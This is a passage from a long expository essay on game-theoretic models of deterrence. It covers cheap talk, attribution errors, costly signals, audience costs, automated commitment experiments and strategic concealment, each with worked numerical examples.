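| w(d·rL + f·w − f) < (rL + w − 1)(d·rL + f·w) | The attack rate after a claim of strength comes out below 1 | 0.63 < 0.651 |

Consider 100 deterrers, of which 20 are strong and 80 weak. In equilibrium, each weak deterrer claims strength with probability 0.625, so 50 of them do and 30 admit weakness. The posterior probability that a deterrer claiming strength is strong is then 20/70, or about 0.286. This equals the adversary's attack cut-off when it expects retaliation whatever it does, so the adversary is willing to randomise.

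The adversary's attack rates must make the weak deterrer indifferent between the two messages. After an admission of weakness, the adversary attacks 32% of the time, which gives the weak deterrer −0.323. After a claim of strength, the weak deterrer gets −1 + 0.7a, which equals −0.323 when a is about 0.97. At that value of a, a strong deterrer gets −0.129 by claiming strength and at most −0.265 by pretending to be weak, so it always claims strength.

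Deterrers who claim strength are thus attacked about three times as often as those who admit weakness. Since 70% of deterrers claim strength, the overall attack rate is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 77%, compared with 100% in the equilibrium where everyone ignores messages. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the deterrers who admit weakness. They give up blanket retaliation, so the adversary has something to gain by restraint.

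### Fewer attacks, or a better-off deterrer

Whether signalling helps depends on what would have happened without it, and the example has three equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages. In the table, mistaken retaliation is the share of all plays of the game in which the deterrer retaliates against an adversary that did not attack.

| Equilibrium | Attacks | Mistaken retaliation | Strong type's payoff | Weak type's payoff | Average payoff |
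|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages ignored, constant attack | 100% | 0% | −0.100 | −0.300 | −0.260 |
| Messages ignored, frequent attack | 91% | 8% | −0.182 | −0.364 | −0.327 |
| Messages partly informative | 77% | 8% | −0.129 | −0.323 | −0.284 |
| Messages ignored, occasional attack | 32% | 13% | −0.265 | −0.323 | −0.311 |

Signalling leaves the deterrer better off than either frequent or occasional attack. It reduces attacks compared with frequent attack, which is deterrence in the ordinary sense, but more than doubles the attack rate compared with occasional attack. Welburn and colleagues call the second result, in which the deterrer gains despite more attacks, anti-deterrence. They explain that the deterrer punishes fewer innocent adversaries when attacks are common, and that the additional attacks fall mostly on strong deterrers, which gain most from retaliating. In the example, the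 weak type does equally well in both equilibria, and the strong type gets the whole benefit.

Whenever the semi-separating equilibrium exists, signalling reduces the number of attacks but leaves the deterrer worse off than under constant attack. The fifth condition, on the prior, is also the condition for constant attack to be an equilibrium. The sixth is equivalent to the requirement that a weak deterrer loses less under constant attack than by admitting weakness. Strong deterrers also prefer constant attack, since their payoff from blanket retaliation rises with every attack.

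The working paper's example of successful deterrence has the same feature. Signalling reduces attacks from 77.2% to 71.5% and raises the deterrer's payoff from −0.375 to −0.322. (The paper gives −0.36 and −0.298, which do not follow from its parameters, but the payoff does rise.) Constant attack is also an equilibrium with those parameters, and it would give the deterrer −0.25. In the paper's example of anti-deterrence, signalling raises attacks from 26% to 73% but improves the deterrer's payoff only slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249.

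The paper does not address how players would arrive at one equilibrium rather than another, as its authors acknowledge. So the model shows that free claims can raise or lower the attack rate, but it does not predict which. The published version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), repeats both results and describes anti-deterrence as "luring" the attacker.

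The benefit of retaliation also matters a lot. A value of 0.9 means that a strong deterrer recovers 90% of its loss by striking back. That is plausible if retaliation cuts an attack short, but much less plausible if the adversary has already copied the files it wanted. A government that recovered little by retaliating would have reason to welcome attacks only if it feared mistaken retaliation even more.

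### Several attackers who hide behind one another

The RAND game has a single adversary, so the deterrer can be wrong about whether an attack took place but not about who was behind it. Welburn and colleagues took their model of alarms from Baliga and colleagues, who allow any number of possible attackers but leave out messages. In Baliga and colleagues' model, at most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to strike, and each privately knows how much it would gain. The deterrer sees either nothing unusual or evidence that may point to one of the attackers, and can retaliate against whomever it suspects.

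The attackers do not care directly about each other, but their choices are connected. If one becomes more aggressive, the deterrer suspects it more after any incident and the others less. The others then face less retaliation when they attack, so they attack more too. Russia seems to have exploited this at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. According to American authorities, its military intelligence agency attacked the event's computers through North Korean internet addresses. The model implies that attackers will most often imitate countries that are aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

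Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium. They assume that the deterrer never retaliates when it has seen nothing unusual, which rules out the blanket retaliation that sustains constant attack in the RAND game. Because there is only one equilibrium, they can work out how better information changes the attack rate.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the newly detected attacks are as easy to attribute as the rest, but can weaken it if they are easily blamed on the wrong party. In one example, Iran is the deterrer, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Each of those two has an opportunity to attack a third of the time, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

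At first, Iran misses a third of attacks by either country. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, so an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Half the Saudi attacks it detects also look Israeli. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%, so an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 16/21, or 76%, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

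Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. If both countries attacked as often as before, only 38% of the attacks that looked Saudi would be Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia would respond by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that looked Israeli would then be Saudi, and Iran's confidence that Israel was behind them would fall from 76% to 62%, so it would stop retaliating against Israel as well. Israel would then also attack at every opportunity. Iran now detects more attacks but punishes none of them, and the overall probability of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

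Baliga and colleagues draw the surprising corollary that a deterrer can be better off not detecting an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker. For instance, if the United States could not detect intrusions by independent hackers, it could more confidently attribute those it did detect to Iraq.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose that an alarm follows three-quarters of North Korean attacks and also sounds a quarter of the time when there is no attack. With the payoffs in their second example, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4. Now suppose the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is weaker evidence of an attack than any alarm was before, because a real attack might have contained the code. The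 United States becomes less willing to retaliate after such alarms, and the attack rate rises to 1/3. This result depends on North Korea knowing how good American detection is, and a secret improvement could only help the United States.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. In the model, a more destructive means of retaliation always improves deterrence, while a milder one can undermine it, because a deterrer that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon instead of the stronger one. The deterrer would do better if it could commit in advance to a retaliation policy. Under the best policy, every attacker attacks less often or equally often, and each faces more retaliation after some kinds of evidence. But after very ambiguous evidence, the deterrer may do best to promise less retaliation than it would otherwise carry out, because when there are fewer attacks, a larger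 share of ambiguous incidents are false alarms.

### Jammed intelligence and alliance votes

Attackers can also interfere with the deterrer's evidence. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) models an adversary that may secretly do something harmful, such as building a nuclear weapon, and a deterrer that decides whether to strike based on an intelligence report that may be wrong. The adversary may be able to jam the deterrer's intelligence, which makes the report no better than a coin toss, and only the adversary knows whether it can. With the payoffs from one of the paper's examples and intelligence that is right 90% of the time, the adversary acts harmfully about 7% of the time if jamming is impossible, and 11% of the time if there is a 10% chance that it can jam. In the second case, an adversary without a jammer acts harmfully only 1% of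 the time, but one with a jammer always does. The adversary's payoff is 0.78 with a jammer and 0.60 without. In general, a stronger suspicion of jamming never benefits either side and can hurt both, because it can lead the deterrer to strike more innocent adversaries. Both could gain if the adversary gave up its jammer and the deterrer believed it had. But once the deterrer was convinced, the adversary would do better to keep the jammer, so its promise to give it up is not credible.

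When the deterrer is an alliance, its members may disagree about the evidence. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an alliance that retaliates if enough members vote for it. As with a threat that leaves something to chance, the adversary attacks if the probability of retaliation is too low given what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose each of four members votes to retaliate with probability 0.75 after a real attack and 0.1 after a false alarm. If two votes are enough, the alliance retaliates after 95% of attacks and 5% of false alarms. If it requires unanimity, mistaken retaliation almost disappears, but the alliance punishes only 32% of attacks, and a gain of less than half the loss from retaliation can be enough for an adversary to attack. Aambø compares voting rules over a range of such probabilities and finds that equal votes with a threshold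 of two out of four, which he calls majority rule although it is only half, usually give the best balance. Leaving out one case in which the members are close to guessing, this rule leads to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms on average. These figures are probably too favourable, because the model treats the members' errors as independent. Allies who share intelligence are likely to make the same mistakes, and additional votes then correct fewer of them.

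## Threats that cost something

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops in the eastern part of the alliance under its own command. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said this was "to send a very clear message to Moscow". Words alone would have cost less, but a government that meant to back down could have said the same thing. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, collect several statements like Stoltenberg's and ask how a deterrer can make its message believable at the lowest cost. The idea of a costly signal goes back to the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 model of the job market treated education as something able workers acquire to set themselves apart.

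A costly signal separates the types if strong deterrers are willing to send it and weak ones are not. Each type compares the signal's cost with what it would gain if the adversary took it for strong. The cost must be no more than the gain for the strong type, and at least as much as the gain for the weak type.

The simple game with hidden capability fails this test if the signal costs both types the same, because escaping attack is worth 1 to the strong type and 2 to the weak type. The cost would have to be at most 1 for the strong type to send the signal and at least 2 to keep the weak type from sending it too.

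Partial separation fails too. Suppose paying lowers the risk of attack enough that some strong deterrers pay. The same reduction is worth twice as much to weak deterrers, so they all pay. A deterrer that pays is then no more likely to be strong than the average deterrer. In the L = 3 game with a prior of 0.2, the adversary attacks the average deterrer, so it would also attack those that paid, and no deterrer would have a reason to pay.

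To distinguish strong deterrers from weak ones, a signal has to lower the weak type's payoff more. Suppose a deterrer can stage a demonstration of its weapon. This lowers a strong deterrer's payoff by 0.5, because it already has a weapon, and a weak deterrer's by 2.5, because it would have to fake one. Only strong deterrers stage the demonstration, and the adversary leaves them alone. Their payoff is 0.5 instead of 0, while weak deterrers still get −1, so the average rises from −0.8 to −0.7. The average would be −0.6 if the adversary could see capability without demonstrations, and the 0.1 difference is the average payoff lost by staging them.

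### Sunk costs and tied hands

Most theories of costly signals assume that each side's resolve is private but everyone knows how strong both sides are. The political scientist James Fearon compared two ways a leader could prove resolve in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a public commitment that their citizens would punish them for breaking. Fearon had modelled this punishment, known as audience costs, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In that model, leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

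Branislav Slantchev's *Military Threats* analyzes the sunk-cost game, in which the deterrer chooses how much to spend and the adversary then gives way or resists. If the adversary resists, the deterrer fights or backs down. Each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much the other does. Although the deterrer could spend any amount, in equilibrium it spends either nothing or one particular sum, so its spending does not rise steadily with how much it values the prize.

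As Fearon put it, the deterrer has to signal "all or nothing", because the adversary needs to know only whether the deterrer would fight, not exactly how much it values the prize. Spending too little to settle that question would leave doubt, and spending more than enough would be wasteful.

The game has many equilibria of this kind, including some in which a deterrer that spends may be bluffing. The intuitive criterion rules out the latter. A deterrer that would back down cannot gain by spending more than the prize is worth to it, so an adversary that sees a large enough sum should conclude that the deterrer would fight. Resolved deterrers can then set themselves apart by spending more than bluffers would. Slantchev adds that this argument works only if some deterrers value the prize highly enough to spend the larger sum, and that some bluffing remains if none do.

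A resolved deterrer loses nothing by tying its hands, because either its threat prevents an attack or it fights and keeps its word. It can therefore stake any penalty for backing down that its citizens would really impose. This is why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. But he also found that tying hands makes war more likely. If an adversary attacks anyway, a deterrer that has staked its reputation may have to fight a war it would rather have avoided, while one that has only spent money can still back down.

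### A signalling rule fixed in advance

Sawada and colleagues look for a cheaper way to sink costs. In their model, a deterrer holds something worth ω to it and v to the adversary. Only the deterrer knows ω, which is high if it is resolved and low if it is unresolved, and only the adversary knows v. The deterrer sends a signal, the adversary attacks or refrains, and the deterrer fights or concedes. If they fight, the deterrer wins with probability p. War costs the deterrer c and the adversary k.

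The numbers below come from one of their examples, with p = 0.6, c = 1.5 and k = 0.4.

| Outcome | Deterrer's payoff | Resolved (ω = 3) | Unresolved (ω = 0.8) | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ω | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attack, then concession | 0 | 0 | 0 | v |
| Attack, then war | pω − c | 0.3 | −1.02 | (1 − p)v − k |

A sunk cost of s lowers the deterrer's payoff by s in every row, while an audience cost of s lowers it only in the middle row.

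With sunk costs, a resolved deterrer fights when attacked, because fighting gives it 0.3 and conceding gives it 0. An unresolved deterrer concedes. An adversary that is certain to meet resistance attacks only if 0.4v − 0.4 is positive, so v must be above 1. In the example, v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.5, so a deterrer known to be resolved deters 40% of adversaries. Every adversary attacks a deterrer known to be unresolved.

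An unresolved deterrer that passed for resolved would escape attack 40% of the time and keep something worth 0.8 to it, a gain of

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A resolved deterrer gains more. It gets 3 if it escapes attack and 0.3 if it has to fight, so the adversary's belief in its resolve is worth

0.4 × (3 − 0.3) = 1.08.

Any sunk cost between 0.32 and 1.08 separates the types. The resolved type has more to gain from looking strong, whereas in the simple game weak deterrers did. It gains more here because it values the prize more and would otherwise fight a costly war to keep it.

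Sawada and colleagues choose among equilibria with the D1 criterion, a stricter relative of the intuitive criterion. Under D1, the adversary attributes an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from sending it under a wider range of responses. That leaves only equilibria in which the types separate, and the cheapest of these has the resolved deterrer burning 0.32. (The available signals in the plotted example rise in steps of 0.1, so this figure comes from the general formula, which assumes that the deterrer can burn exactly that amount.)

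Suppose the deterrer can bind itself to a signalling rule before it learns how much it will value the prize. The rule states which signal the deterrer will send if it turns out to be resolved and which if it turns out to be unresolved, and the adversary knows the rule. The rule does not commit the deterrer to fight, so it can still concede after sending the signal.

An unresolved deterrer that has to follow the rule cannot imitate a resolved one, so the costly act no longer has to be too costly to copy and only has to look different from doing nothing. The deterrer therefore picks the least costly act available, which costs 0.1 in the example. A resolved deterrer's payoff rises from 1.06 to 1.28. The risk of war stays the same, because in both cases war happens only when an undeterrable adversary attacks a resolved deterrer.

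This rule is best when at most half of deterrers are resolved. When more than half are, the deterrer does better by reversing it, so that unresolved deterrers burn the money and resolved ones do nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 deterrers are resolved. Burning 0.1 each would cost the resolved deterrers 8 in total, but the unresolved ones only 2. The adversary learns the same thing either way, since the rule fixes what each act means. Sawada and colleagues call this the reversal of meaning, since a costly act now reveals that the deterrer would concede.

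The saving is largest when resolve is common. If 95% of deterrers are resolved, the average payoff is 1.01 when each resolved deterrer has to burn 0.32 to prove it. If nobody could signal, the average would be 1.21, because adversaries would already be fairly sure they would meet resistance. The option of burning money therefore makes the deterrer worse off on average, since a resolved deterrer that didn't pay would look unresolved. The reversed rule raises the average to 1.31.

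The deterrer must also gain on average when the adversary learns its type, or it would have no reason to adopt a revealing rule. Sawada and colleagues formalize this by assuming that the deterrer's expected payoff is a convex function of the adversary's belief. The assumption holds in the example because each avoided attack is worth 2.7 to a resolved deterrer and only 0.8 to an unresolved one, so the deterrer would rather avoid an attack when it is resolved than when it is not. They prove that the assumption also holds for some other common distributions of v, if the adversary's average valuation is high enough relative to its cost of war.

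The reversed rule saves money but is harder to keep. Under the ordinary rule, an unresolved deterrer could gain 0.22 by breaking it, since it would pay 0.1 to obtain protection worth 0.32. Under the reversed rule, it could gain 0.42, because it would save the 0.1 and still obtain the protection. A government would have to spend money to announce that it was not going to fight while an adversary was deciding whether to attack. Sawada and colleagues assume that the rule cannot be broken and leave weaker forms of commitment to later work, so their results do not show how much of the saving would remain if governments sometimes broke it.

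### When audience costs are too small

If the deterrer can create a large enough audience cost, it doesn't need such a rule. In the example, a penalty of about 0.53 for backing down is enough to separate the types. An unresolved deterrer that bluffed would gain 0.8 from each of the 40% of adversaries that stayed away and lose 0.53 to each of the 60% that attacked, so it would break even on average. The resolved deterrer never incurs the penalty and gets 1.38, more than it gets under the ordinary rule with sunk costs. Sawada and colleagues prove that a large enough audience cost always gives the deterrer a higher average payoff than sunk costs, even when it can commit to a signalling rule.

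The penalty has to be larger than a sunk cost with the same effect, because a bluffer incurs the penalty only when an adversary attacks. The more adversaries a resolved deterrer can deter, the less often anyone tests a bluff, and the larger the penalty must be.

In their second example, the deterrer cannot create such a penalty. The only change from the first example is that v runs from 0 to 1.5, so a deterrer known to be resolved keeps away two-thirds of adversaries instead of 40%. A penalty would now have to reach 1.6 to make bluffing unprofitable, but at 1.02 an unresolved deterrer already finds backing down as bad as war. It then prefers to commit to fighting, since most adversaries will stay away if it does.

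Suppose the largest available penalty is only 0.6, and 45 of 100 deterrers are resolved. All 45 make the threat, and so do 10 of the 55 unresolved ones. The adversary knows that some threats are bluffs, so it attacks 57% of those that threaten, compared with 33% if it were certain they would fight. Many of the extra attacks hit resolved deterrers, and each of those leads to a war that better information would have prevented.

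| Means of signalling | Probability of war | Deterrer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, no commitment | 15% | 0.71 |
| Sunk cost, rule fixed in advance | 15% | 0.90 |
| Audience cost of at most 0.6 | 26% | 0.66 |
| Audience cost of 1.02 or a little more | 33% | 1.05 |

The last row shows Fearon's trade-off. With the large penalty, every deterrer is ready to fight, so a third of them end up at war, more than twice as many as with sunk costs. Deterrers still prefer the large penalty because they never give up the prize without a fight and most adversaries stay away. Governments that cared about the harm war does to others might choose differently.

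The small penalty gives the deterrer a lower payoff and a higher risk of war than sunk costs do. In this example, sunk costs without commitment are better for the deterrer as long as fewer than about 85% of deterrers are resolved. A signalling rule is better at any share, provided a signal with a low enough cost is available.

A somewhat larger audience cost can hurt the deterrer. Suppose 90% of deterrers are resolved. Every deterrer then makes the strongest public threat it can, whether the largest available penalty is 0.1 or 0.6. Because they all make the same threat, the adversary learns nothing from it and attacks 48% of the time in both cases. The larger penalty only makes unresolved deterrers lose more when they back down.

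The size of real audience costs is therefore important. Sawada and colleagues think there is fairly good evidence that such costs exist, but much weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader.

### Laws and automated systems

Sawada and colleagues propose two ways for a government to bind itself to a signalling rule. The first is a law that requires certain visible and costly acts under certain conditions. They point to DEFCON, the American system of defence readiness levels, which links threat levels to military preparations planned in advance. The alert during the Cuban missile crisis was both informative and expensive, as the model requires. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its state of alert, but he also wanted the bomber force to stand down as soon as possible because the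 alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

It was not binding, though, since McNamara and his colleagues were discussing whether to change it. The readiness levels also respond to danger, whereas the model's rule responds to how much the government cares about what is at stake. Somebody would have to judge that, and an official who wanted to protect the country could report high resolve even if it was low. Even a law that compelled an agency to act on the report would not by itself make the report honest. Sawada and colleagues present the existing systems only as building blocks, which seems right.

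Their second proposal is an automated system that assesses resolve, chooses the signal and carries it out. It could, for instance, issue a warning that triggers costly preparations or fire ammunition where it will hurt nobody. They cite *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear launch, as evidence that people regard automation as a commitment.

Automated launch is more drastic than automated signalling because it removes the choice between fighting and conceding. Slantchev's book models such a threat by letting the deterrer choose the probability that resistance will lead to war without any further decision. A deterrer that would fight anyway loses nothing by making war certain, so choosing a lower risk would reveal that a deterrer is unresolved. Unresolved deterrers that value the prize enough therefore make war certain too. Only adversaries that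 are ready to fight then resist, as they would if every threat were sincere, but when one does, the unresolved deterrers cannot back out. War is more likely than with sunk costs. Slantchev also reports the objection that leaders in real crises usually try to reduce the shared risk of disaster.

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Dead Hand system monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision.

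Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. In one version he kept control of the weapons, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected such an attack.

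In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automated. Under automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11% when he kept control. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

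The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, had a different result. The politicians put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions, but their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine controlled the launch, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either explanation could hold even if they did not see the automated threat as a firmer commitment.

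These results give Sawada and colleagues only limited support. The members of the public treated automation as a commitment, but the people whose decisions would matter most gave no sign of it in their estimates. All the participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real adversary would have to find that out and consider whether someone could switch the system off again. Finally, the experiments automated the response to an attack rather than the signalling, so they did not test whether an adversary would believe that a machine's costly warning, or its silence, truthfully reflected the government's resolve.

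### Military moves that add to fighting power

NATO's troops in the east cost money, but they can also fight. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that almost nothing a government does with its armed forces is a pure sunk cost, because even money spent only to impress usually improves the odds of winning. In his book, he suggests a possible exception in the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War, since they would not have changed the outcome of an all-out nuclear war. Better odds make war more attractive compared with conceding, so mobilisation also ties the government's hands.

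In his model, the deterrer first decides how much to spend on its forces. The adversary then gives up or spends on forces of its own. If it spends, the deterrer concedes or resists, and if the deterrer resists, the adversary attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of the total forces. Both sides know that the prize is worth 0.6 to the deterrer, but only the adversary knows its own value for the prize, which could be anything from 0 to 1. War costs the deterrer 0.2 in addition to what it has spent.

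Slantchev computed the equilibrium for two different costs of war to the adversary.

| | War costs the adversary 0.35 | War costs the adversary 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer's spending | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Adversary gives up | 33% | 36% |
| Adversary mobilises, deterrer concedes | 67% | 45% |
| War | 0% | 19% |
| Deterrer's average payoff | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In the first case, every adversary that values the prize at 0.33 or more spends 0.33 on mobilising, and the deterrer concedes. About 13% of those that mobilise are bluffing and would back down if the deterrer resisted. The deterrer knows this, but its force is so small that it would have only about an 18% chance of winning a war against those that aren't bluffing, so it never resists.

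Bluffing therefore occurs here, although neither sunk costs nor tied hands allowed it in Fearon's models. A leader who ties their hands with words can deter every bluffer by staking an enormous penalty, without spending anything. Troops cost money, which limits how much even a highly resolved adversary will spend to frighten the deterrer, so a moderately interested one may be able to match it. The deterrer could have prevented all bluffing by spending about 0.28, but it prefers to save the money and take the risk.

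In the second case, the adversary loses little by fighting, and nobody bluffs. Adversaries that value the prize below 0.36 give up. Those that value it above 0.55 spend 0.50 on mobilisation, which is enough to make the deterrer concede. Wars follow the smaller mobilisations of those in between, which value the prize enough to fight for it but not enough to spend 0.50. The adversaries that value the prize most therefore run no risk of war, because they can spend money instead. In models that fix the balance of power, by contrast, a side generally runs a greater risk of war the more it stands to gain from one.

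Mobilisation can also create resolve that a government did not have before. Suppose the deterrer knows that the prize is worth 0.5 to the adversary. Even the best war the deterrer could fight would leave it with −0.02, so it would do better to concede the prize at the start, for a payoff of 0. But it can deter the adversary by spending 0.37 on mobilisation. That money is gone whether or not it then fights. Fighting would use up a further 0.2 but give it about an 86% chance of winning a prize it values at 0.6, so fighting is now worth about 0.32 more than conceding. The adversary can see this and gives up.

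If the deterrer doesn't know how much the adversary values the prize, the same step may cause a war. The deterrer then spends only 0.25, a compromise between the amounts that would suit different adversaries. This is too little to deter an adversary that values the prize at 0.5, but enough to make the deterrer unwilling to back down. The adversary reveals its valuation when it mobilises, but by then both sides prefer war to giving way.

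### From hidden resolve to hidden capability

The separation condition applies to any hidden type, including hidden capability. Whether a sunk cost that is equal for both types can meet it depends on which type gains more from the adversary's belief. Resolved deterrers gain more in Sawada and colleagues' model because they value the prize more, but strong deterrers in the simple game gain less than weak ones because an attack does them less harm. An equal cost could still separate strong from weak if strong deterrers had more to protect, for example if governments armed themselves most heavily where they had most to lose.

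Audience costs have no direct use in the simple game, where both types respond to every attack and so nobody backs down. The nearest equivalent would be a penalty for a deterrer that claimed strength and then responded weakly. It could stop bluffing only if some adversaries attacked even deterrers they believed to be strong, since otherwise nobody would discover the bluff. If one adversary in ten did so, a weak deterrer that claimed strength would escape attack nine times in ten and gain 2 each time, so the penalty would have to be at least 18. If half did, a penalty of 2 would be enough.

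A signalling rule fixed in advance doesn't depend on which type gains more, so it can work for capability too, but the best rule is different. In the L = 3 game, where 20 of 100 deterrers are strong, a rule that revealed every type would give an average payoff of about −0.6. If strong deterrers instead always stay silent, while weak ones burn 0.1 a quarter of the time and otherwise stay silent, the 80 silent deterrers consist of 20 strong and 60 weak ones. A silent deterrer is then strong with probability 0.25, exactly the attack cut-off, so the adversary gains nothing by attacking it. The adversary attacks only the 20 weak deterrers that burn money, and the average payoff is 0.58.

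The difference arises because protection is worth more to weak deterrers in this game, so a good rule makes as many of them as possible indistinguishable from strong ones. The costly act again reveals weakness, even though strong deterrers are in the minority, because silence is more common and the rarer act should be the costly one. A weak deterrer has a strong incentive to cheat, since it gets −1.1 if it obeys the rule and burns money, but 1 if it stays silent.

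Slantchev's point about military moves matters most for capability, since they change it. Suppose that any deterrer in the L = 3 game can buy a weapon that does an extra harm of x to an attacker. If all of them buy it, the adversary learns nothing about who was strong to begin with, and attacking is worth

0.8 × (1 − x) − 0.2 × (3 + x) = 0.2 − x.

Extra harm of more than 0.2 therefore deters the adversary from attacking anyone. Both types will buy the weapon if it costs less than 1, because each would otherwise suffer a loss of at least 1 from an attack. The purchase therefore doesn't reveal the buyer's type, but the extra harm still deters the adversary.

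A strong deterrer may also choose not to show its strength. In a war, a country benefits from surprise if its enemy has underestimated it. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev models a state that wants to look strong while it bargains and weak if fighting breaks out. He shows that a strong state may then imitate a weak one, so an adversary that sees no costly signal cannot safely conclude that the deterrer is weak.

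## When vagueness or concealment pays

The word "ambiguity" covers three policies. A government may refuse to say whether it will respond to an attack, as the United States does about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It may promise a response but not say how. The Eisenhower administration said it would answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing" (quoted in Snyder and Borghard 2011, *The Cost of Empty Threats*). In 1991, President George H. W. Bush threatened Saddam Hussein with severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, but did not say whether it would be nuclear. Finally, a government may hide its capabilities, as Israel does by never confirming that it has nuclear weapons.

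American policy on Taiwan leaves the adversary in doubt about resolve, and Israel's policy does the same for capability. Bush's warning left doubt only about how much of America's known capability he would use.

### The argument that silence reveals weakness

The standard argument against concealment comes from the economics of selling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a similar result independently. Applied to deterrence, the argument needs four premises:

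1. The deterrer knows its own capability, and the adversary knows that it does.
2. The deterrer can prove its capability, for instance to inspectors. It can also stay silent, but it cannot fake a proof.
3. Proof costs nothing.
4. The stronger the adversary believes the deterrer to be, the better off the deterrer is.

Suppose deterrers come in five equally common strengths, from 1 to 5. If all of them stay silent, the adversary assumes an average strength of 3, so those with strengths 4 and 5 do better to prove it. The average among the silent then falls to 2, so those with strength 3 do better to prove theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so those with strength 2 follow and only the weakest stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

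In the simple game with L = 3 and a prior of 0.2, unravelling happens as the argument predicts. The adversary attacks anyone who stays silent, so a strong deterrer gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by proving its strength. All strong deterrers therefore prove their strength, and the adversary attacks only the rest, as it would if it could see capability.

With L = 1000 and a prior of one half, the fourth premise fails. The adversary already leaves silent deterrers alone, so a strong deterrer gets 1 whether or not it proves its strength. Universal silence is therefore an equilibrium, and a robust one. If there were 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak deterrers, and 999 of the strong ones proved their strength, the chance of meeting the last strong one would still be just enough to protect the 1,000 weak ones. But the game also has an equilibrium in which every strong deterrer proves its strength. The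 adversary then takes silence as a sign of weakness and would attack a strong deterrer that stayed silent.

Silence is harder to sustain if adversaries differ in how much they would lose by attacking a strong deterrer. Suppose that one adversary in a hundred would lose so little that it attacks when the prior probability of strength is one half, but not when it is certain the deterrer is strong. Silence is then worth 0.99 to a strong deterrer and proof is worth 1, so strong deterrers give proof, and silence exposes the weak ones. If giving proof reduced their payoff by more than 0.01, strong deterrers would stay silent. When the prior already deters almost everyone, a small loss from disclosure can therefore determine whether strong deterrers disclose.

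How the adversary interprets silence also depends on what it expects strong deterrers to do. Under the reversed signalling rule that Sawada and colleagues describe, the deterrer that stays silent is the one that would fight.

### When the deterrer chooses its capability

So far chance has determined who is strong. Suppose instead that every deterrer in the L = 1000 game starts out weak and can become strong by spending 0.1. If the adversary can see capability, every deterrer does so, the adversary never attacks, and each deterrer gets 0.9.

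If the adversary cannot see capability, deterrers have no reason to arm unless the adversary sometimes attacks, so both sides randomise. In equilibrium, one deterrer in 1,001 arms and the adversary attacks 10% of the time. Armed and unarmed deterrers then have the same expected payoff, 0.8. Concealment lowers the deterrer's average payoff by 0.1 when deterrers choose whether to arm, whereas it raised the average by 1 when chance determined capability.

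Under concealment, almost nobody arms. This doesn't benefit the adversary here, because the deterrer's weapons harm it only if it attacks. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) instead models an adversary that would rather the weapons did not exist.

Their deterrer is a small power that can pay to develop advanced weapons, though the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The adversary is a big power that alone knows how much it would gain by attacking. "Doves" would lose even by attacking an unarmed country, "opportunists" want to attack only an unarmed one, and "hawks" want to attack in either case. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy", meaning it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists.

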